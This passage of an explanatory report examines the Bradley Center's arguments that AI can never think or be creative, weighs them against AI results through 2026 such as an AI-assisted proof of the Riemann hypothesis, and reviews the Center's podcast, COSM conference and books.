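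In *Pursuing Truth and Trust in AI and LLMs* (2025), an episode of Intelligent Design the Future, another Discovery Institute podcast, Dembski says that the law puts "a fundamental limitation on the creativity of these systems". Mathematics suggests otherwise, because finding a proof within a human lifetime can be a great discovery even though the proof adds almost no information, in this sense, to the axioms and the statement of the theorem. It adds so little because a short program that listed every possible proof in order would eventually reach any theorem that follows from the axioms.

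Dembski's more practical worry, about models that learn from their own output, has some support. Researchers have found that models degrade when they train on text that earlier models wrote, because the rarer kinds of content disappear. Dembski concludes that AI will always need people to supply new ideas. But the damage comes from using the output without a reliable check. AlphaZero, a program he discusses in the same essay, became very strong at chess by playing millions of games against itself, with the rules deciding who had won. Dembski replies that this works only where success is easy to measure. That is a reasonable limit, but success is easy to measure in many areas, including much of mathematics and programming.

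### Progress since 2018

Dembski's description of a library of narrow programs was fair for most products of 2018, but the claim of "zero headway" was already too strong. A month before the launch, OpenAI had released the first of its GPT models. The model learned from a large collection of books, and the company's researchers then adapted it to a dozen language tasks.

Dembski gives a clearer test in his 2024 essay, where he says that general intelligence would require machines to learn new skills for which nobody had explicitly programmed them. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests almost exactly this by putting an AI system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal and how to reach it. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 percent with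 software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The gap shows how much the software around a model matters, but preserving the model's reasoning does not give it a ready-made solution to any particular environment.

*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) includes proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among recent AI results. The hypothesis extends a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859, and it was among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

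An ordinary chatbot may be better evidence of breadth. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied the main idea when Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Dembski has used chatbots to draft business plans, test his vocabulary and improve his prose. A product that does all this is not a narrow method for one well-defined problem, so the third step of Dembski's argument is no longer true.

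Machines still don't match people at everything. The same Nautilus article describes a new test on which some newer models do worse than older ones. Dembski's list of what would impress him includes plumbing and electrical work, and none of these results involve either. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, but he did not say how he was defining it.

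*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, not as a single unified capacity. On this view, a machine can be far better than people at some things and surprisingly bad at others, and there may be no moment when it becomes "general". Dembski's "universal instrument", by contrast, assumes a single faculty that a mind either has or lacks.

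The progress also affects the Center's practical advice. Digital wellness is worth pursuing however capable machines become. But Dembski told workers to respond to automation by moving on to harder work, which helps only if machines don't become able to do that work too.

### What Dembski and Marks say now

Dembski's conclusion became firmer as the technology improved. In an April 2021 book review for Mind Matters, he agreed that AI research was producing results only on narrow problems. In the 2024 essay, he went beyond saying that evidence for AGI was lacking and claimed that it "will never exist". He acknowledged that language is a very general instrument, but still called language models "domain specific". Treating the use of language in context as a single domain makes the term so broad that it's hard to see what it would exclude.

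He also predicted that people would use AI to create a false impression that AGI had arrived. Fakes are a real risk, and he cites a popular video of a computer-generated robot playing table tennis. But he could also use the prediction to dismiss almost any success, unless he says beforehand what would count as genuine evidence.

By July 2025 he had made some concessions. In Intelligent Design the Future's *Can AI Accurately Portray Intelligent Design?* (2025), he says he did not see large language models coming. He had expected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to remain a problem "forever", and now thinks a language model could pass it. When his host reminds him of his claim that such models have no substantive connection to truth, he says he would "back off on that a bit". He recalls that he long doubted computers would ever match the best chess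 players, but he still does not expect AGI.

Marks has not softened his position. In the notice for his January 2026 talk, he says that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding" and compares this limit to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians have proved that impossibility from exact definitions, but there is no generally accepted proof that a computer cannot understand.

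### Consciousness and understanding

The results of 2026 do not refute everything the Center says about minds, because a machine might solve any problem it is given and still have no experiences. Dembski distinguished problem-solving from experience in 2018, when he listed consciousness and "Chinese rooms" as separate arguments for the Center to explore.

Searle uses the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese messages. His replies are perfect, but he understands none of them. A common objection is that the whole system might understand even if the man does not, just as a person understands English even though no single brain cell does.

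In Dembski's version, people open and close a vast number of doors in a pattern that carries out an algorithm, with an open door standing for one and a closed door for zero. If human minds are algorithms, the right pattern of doors could experience sharing a glass of wine with a loved one, an idea he says "seems bonkers".

It does seem absurd, and nobody has explained how computation could produce experience. But nobody has explained how brain cells produce it either, and billions of cells passing chemicals around would seem just as unlikely to produce it if we didn't already know that people are conscious. Dembski can accept this, since he doesn't think matter alone produces the mind. For a reader who thinks it does, the example of the doors gives no reason to treat computers differently from brains.

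*Is AI Truly Creative?* (Mind Matters, 2025) holds that creativity remains uniquely human, and rightly asks for a rigorous definition and a test. If creativity means producing ideas that are new and valuable, then AI has shown it in mathematics. If it also requires a conscious creator, no test of a machine's output can establish whether the machine is creative.

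## What has the Center produced since 2018?

Most of the Center's output is commentary for general readers, and nearly all the figures on its audience come from its own annual reviews.

### The website and podcast

The website opened in 2018 as Mind Matters. Discovery Institute's podcast, *Mind Matters*, began the same year, according to its Apple Podcasts page. Marks told AI and Faith that the site differs from others because its contributors include brain surgeons, economists, lawyers and engineers, while many outlets rely on "untutored journalists".

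The Center gave figures for 2020 and 2021 in its reviews on Mind Matters. It gave figures for 2022 in *Non-Computable You*, a Mind Matters review with the same title as a book by Marks.

| Year | Articles | Audience | New podcast episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 500 | More than 800,000 website users, plus more than 330,000 through Apple News | More than 50 |
| 2021 | More than 850 | Nearly 2 million users | More than 50 |
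| 2022 | More than 800 | More than 2.3 million users | More than 40 |

The Center reported that its users rose by 82 percent in 2021. That figure is correct only if the increase is measured from the combined 2020 audience of about 1.1 million, so the later totals probably also include Apple News readers.

The growth may also have had little to do with AI. In 2022, a single article about whether findings from the James Webb Space Telescope cast doubt on the Big Bang drew more than 740,000 page views. One reader can account for several page views, but the article evidently brought in a good part of that year's traffic.

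People downloaded the 2020 podcast episodes 130,000 times, or at most about 2,600 times each. All these numbers measure the Center's reach, but not its influence on research, policy or readers' opinions.

The Mind Matters podcast released episode 121 in February 2021 and had reached episode 373 by December 2025, which is about one a week. Not every episode is new. Episode 373, *Robert J. Marks Remembers Tech Pioneer Walter Bradley*, repeats a conversation from Intelligent Design the Future's *Robert Marks Remembers ID and Tech Pioneer Walter Bradley* (2025). Intelligent Design the Future also reruns Mind Matters episodes.

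Marks was still director in November 2026. By then he and Pat Flynn shared hosting of the podcast, which Austin Egbert directed and edited. O'Leary edited the written site until at least late 2025.

### COSM

George Gilder designs the technology conference COSM, first held in 2019, and Steven Buri, the institute's president, helps him organize it. Marks told AI and Faith that he was "astonished" at how many prominent people Gilder knew. Early speakers included the investor Peter Thiel, the publisher Steve Forbes, and Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about machines Dembski had singled out for criticism at the Center's launch.

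The organizers had to postpone the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic. More than 200 people came in 2021, when Gilder debated China policy with Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. In a survey afterwards, 98 percent of attendees said they would recommend the event, though the Center's review on Mind Matters does not include the number of replies.

The organizers have sometimes included speakers who disagree with the Center's views. In 2022 Marks and George Montañez, by then a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, shared a panel with Blake Lemoine. Google had fired Lemoine after he suggested that LaMDA, one of its language models, had become sentient.

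The Center's part in COSM seems to have shrunk, at least in the publicity. Its staff called the 2021 meeting "the Bradley Center's", described the Center as lead sponsor in 2022, and named it as a sponsor again on Mind Matters in 2024. In 2025 the institute moved COSM from the Seattle area to Scottsdale, Arizona, to be near the state's growing chip industry. In its press release, the Discovery Institute (2025) credited Gilder with the idea and didn't mention the Center. The Center is also missing from COSM's list of 2026 sponsors. Since the institute runs both the Center and COSM, it may only have changed which program it credits.

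COSM's *2026 Agenda*, for November 18 to 20, lists about twenty sessions, most of them on chips, the economy, China, robots and water. Three are about minds or creativity. One of these, a panel called "Non-Computable You", has no obvious dissenter. It consists of Marks and two colleagues from the institute, with Jay Richards, a senior fellow there, as moderator. Another, "What Makes a Mind?", seems more likely to include disagreement, since it pairs Richards with the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri, author of *The Emergent Mind*.

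### The books of 2020

Besides the biography of Bradley and the new edition of *The Mystery of Life's Origin*, the Center published two short books on AI in 2020.

In *The Case for Killer Robots*, Marks argues that the United States has to develop lethal AI weapons, including autonomous ones, because its adversaries are doing so and the side with the best technology usually dominates. He gave more than 30 interviews about it. The argument is partly persuasive where no enforceable ban exists, since a country can't protect itself just by refusing to build something. But the country's rivals can use the same reasoning, and the argument doesn't settle how much autonomy a weapon should have. An army could have targeting software as good as its rivals' and still require a person to approve every strike.

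Marks did tell AI and Faith that dangerous AI must do what its designers intended, and no more, "above all reasonable doubt". This is a very high standard for software used in the confusion of battle, and Marks himself has given a reason to doubt that engineers can meet it. In a column for the conservative news outlet Newsmax, quoted in Mind Matters' *Bradley Center*, he warns that more complex systems have more ways to go wrong.

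The philosopher Angus Menuge, a guest on the Center's podcast, has since said that AI should never make the final decision on a serious moral question, which would rule out the autonomous weapons that Marks defends. His remarks appear in Intelligent Design the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), a rerun of a Mind Matters episode.

In *Gaming AI*, subtitled "Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs", Gilder argues that computers excel at games like chess and Go because the symbols on the board are all there is to the game. Outside games, symbols stand for things, and he thinks a person has to make that connection. This is a reasonable explanation of AI's early success at games, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. AlphaFold, which Menuge mentions on the podcast, has succeeded outside games. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists have confirmed many of its predictions in the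 laboratory, though people still decide what to do with the results.

### *Non-Computable You* and the halting problem

Marks's main book on AI came out in 2022. In a press release, *Are Future Humans Doomed To Be Replaced By Artificial Intelligence* (PR Newswire, 2022), the institute promised to explain why AI "will never replicate humans". Marks gave more than 40 interviews, including one on national television. A video on the book's themes, part of the YouTube series Science Uprising, had more than 300,000 views within a few months.

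The mathematical starting point is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

Suppose someone had written such a program, H. A programmer could then build another program, D, that takes the code of any program P and runs H to check whether P stops when run on its own code. If H outputs yes, D loops forever. If H outputs no, D stops. So when D runs on its own code, it stops if H outputs that it won't, and it runs forever if H outputs that it will stop. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

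Marks's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computers can only carry out algorithms.
2. Some problems, such as the halting problem, are beyond every algorithm.
3. Human creativity, understanding and sentience are also beyond every algorithm.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have them.

Turing's proof supports the second step, but the dispute is over the third. Creativity isn't necessarily uncomputable just because some tasks are.

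The argument would be much stronger if people could solve the halting problem, because that would show that human thought goes beyond any algorithm. The standard objection is that nobody has shown that they can. For example, a program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture dates from 1742, and more than 250 years later mathematicians still could not say whether the program would stop.

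People can solve some cases, but so can programs. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which of Turing's idealized machines with two symbols and five internal states eventually halt when started from a blank tape. Its members did this mostly by writing programs that recognized particular kinds of endless behavior, then handled about a dozen difficult machines one at a time. Marks could point out that people had to invent the methods, but inventing methods for some cases falls far short of being able to solve all of them, which the comparison with Turing's theorem requires.

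The objection has come up on the Center's own podcast. When Menuge and Marks were discussing Turing's proof in the 2026 episode, Flynn said of the halting problem that "we can't solve it either". Menuge agreed that he didn't want to put much weight on it.

Menuge relies on a simpler contrast between a person, who can notice being stuck in a loop and stop, and a computer, which needs something outside the loop to interrupt it. He adds that a programmer who fixes the problem with extra code has, formally, made a different machine. But the programmer can include a monitor from the start that records what the program has done and ends any procedure that returns to exactly the same state. Menuge would presumably say that the monitor is outside the loop. The same may be true of a bored person, though, if one process in the brain does the repetitive task and another detects that it's pointless.

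### *Minding the Brain*

Menuge, Brian Krouse and Marks edited *Minding the Brain* (2023), a large collection by philosophers, computer scientists, neuroscientists and others. Its central claim is that the mind is more than the brain. This is a stronger claim than that computers can't think, which could be true even if brains alone produced minds, as long as computers couldn't copy how brains do it.

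One of Marks's favorite arguments is that if we were "computers made of meat", surgically dividing the brain into its left and right halves should turn one person into two. He makes it in Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 47*, citing Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who performs such operations and who spoke at the Center's launch.

However, surgeons who do this to treat epilepsy cut the main bundle of fibers between the hemispheres and leave deeper connections in place. The results are also stranger than Marks suggests. When Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed a picture only to the right hemisphere, patients would say they had seen nothing and then pick out the matching object with their left hand. Researchers still disagree about whether such patients have one mind or two, so it is hard to use them as evidence that the mind does not depend on the brain.

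Another argument is about self-control. The physiologist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity builds up before people are aware of deciding to move, but he thought they could still veto the movement. Marks calls this "free won't", and says on the podcast that he used it to give up cigarettes. He also reports Egnor's claim that nobody has found a brain signal for the veto. But in 2007 the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard reported extra activity in part of the frontal cortex when people cancelled a movement they were about to make. Even if nobody had found a signal, that might only have meant that nobody had looked in the right way.

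In the 2026 episode, Menuge himself argues that numbers and the laws of logic are not in space or time, so no physical system can interact with them. He says people nevertheless know that some mathematical statements must be true, and concludes that something in people is immaterial.

How we know about abstract things is a hard question, and materialists don't agree on an answer. But Menuge accepts that people may not interact with numbers either, and says that we "simply perceive them". This names the ability without explaining it. If we can perceive numbers without interacting with them, it's not obvious why a physical brain couldn't do the same.

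He also argues that machines lack insight because engineers can retrain them on bad data until they lose a rule they had learned, while a person who sees why two plus two is four will not stop believing it. The comparison seems unfair to machines, because retraining directly changes a model's internal connections. The closest equivalent for a person is probably a brain injury, which can destroy knowledge of arithmetic.

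### From chatbot errors to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2020 the podcast's subjects included the stock market, virtual reality and the evolution of consciousness. By the second half of 2025 chatbots had become a major subject on the website. Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs)* page collects these articles, including "GPT 5.0 Doesn't Understand But Is Eager to Please" and one about the same model's trouble with a rotated game of tic-tac-toe. Other articles warn about students who trust chatbots and people who treat them as friends. The tone is almost always skeptical, although one headline calls "wide AI" "a genuine advance".

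Some of this is useful to readers who have heard only the companies' side, but it is weak evidence for the Center's larger thesis. A writer who finds that GPT-5 can't label a picture correctly has learned something about GPT-5. If the writer's explanation is that machines don't understand words, and a later model gets the labels right, the writer has to conclude either that the later model understands words or that the task never required understanding.

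In the 2026 episode, Marks puts less weight on failures of this kind. He expects AI to pass all sorts of tests, and says a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad was no surprise because the answers were already in the system's training data. This is a poor explanation because the organizers set new problems every year and keep them secret until the contest.

He distinguishes "horizontal" innovation, which combines existing ideas, from real creativity. His example of horizontal innovation is an Erdős problem that OpenAI's system solved by bringing in a different area of mathematics. Menuge makes a similar distinction and offers Einstein's curved spacetime as an example of the higher kind. Yet Einstein's theory used a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in the 1850s. We often admire human discoveries in large part because they bring in ideas from another area.

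Marks then says that AI would show creativity if it could solve a famous, well-studied problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis or the Collatz conjecture. Later in the conversation he adds that it would have to do so "without human intervention", and that he would then reassess his view of AI, "but it isn't going to happen".

On November 20, 2026, the last day of COSM and the day after the panel on human creativity, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

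The result does not meet Marks's stricter condition. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Marks also said that when a person guides an AI to a proof, the person should probably get the credit.

But Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and Claude can't have looked up a proof that nobody had found.

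The proof also bears on Menuge's claim that AI can only find patterns in past examples and so could never prove that something must be true. A proof in Lean derives its conclusion from axioms, regardless of past examples. Menuge can still say that Claude doesn't understand what it proved.

This also relates to the halting problem. Mathematicians can write a program that checks whole numbers one by one and stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge and Claude have therefore shown that this program will never stop, which people working alone had been unable to do.

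### How the output compares with the four programs

Most of the work the Center has reported falls under communication, one of the four programs it set up. That program includes the website, podcast, interviews, videos and most of COSM.

The Center's support for research has gone mainly to books. *Minding the Brain* is the closest to a scholarly project, and the Center had plans for it by 2021 at the latest. In the 2020 review, the Center's staff listed "original research" among the ways they spread its work, but they left the phrase out of the equivalent sentence a year later. Marks has written more than 160 journal articles, according to the Center, but he is also a full-time professor, so these articles can't automatically be counted as the Center's output.

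The annual reviews for 2020 to 2022 mention no courses, teaching methods or competitions for entrepreneurs. The staff wrote the reviews to attract donors and had good reason to include any such work, which suggests there was little to report in those three years. The Center may still have done such work in other years, or made small grants that nobody thought worth mentioning. The institute also has a separate education program, the American Center for Transforming Education, whose director was due to speak about vocational training at COSM in 2026.

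The Center's clearest example of applied work is the solar phone-charging project it sponsored in Haiti. The project was modest but closely matched the original plan.
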